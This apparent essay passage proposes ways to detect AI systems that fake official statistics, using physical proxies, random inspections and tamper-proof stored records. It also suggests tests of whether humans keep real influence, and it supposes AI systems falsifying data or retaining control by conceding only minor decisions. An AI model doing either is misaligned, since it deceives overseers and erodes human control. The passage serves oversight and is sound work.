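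Suppose official growth used to exceed a physical estimate by 0.2 percentage points everywhere. After some regions let AI systems compile their statistics, the gap rises to 1 point in those regions and 0.5 points elsewhere. The change in lamps, or something else that affects every region, may explain 0.3 points of the 0.8-point increase in the regions using AI. Faking is one possible explanation for the remaining 0.5 points. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of the factories in the accounts and count what they find.

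Unexpected measures are especially valuable because they are harder to fake in advance. Governments in the 1990s had little reason to worry that economists would use satellite images of lights at night to check their GDP figures. Once a government knows about the method, it could light empty roads. People could keep future checks unexpected by storing raw satellite images, water samples and paper records where AI systems can't alter them, and deciding later what to test.

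Loss of human influence needs different tests. A city could hand its hospital waiting list back to human staff for a month and see whether they can still run it. A legislature could check how often it changes a policy against the advice of AI systems, and whether those changes take effect. These tests would have to include decisions with large consequences, because a system could keep its influence while letting people win the small ones.
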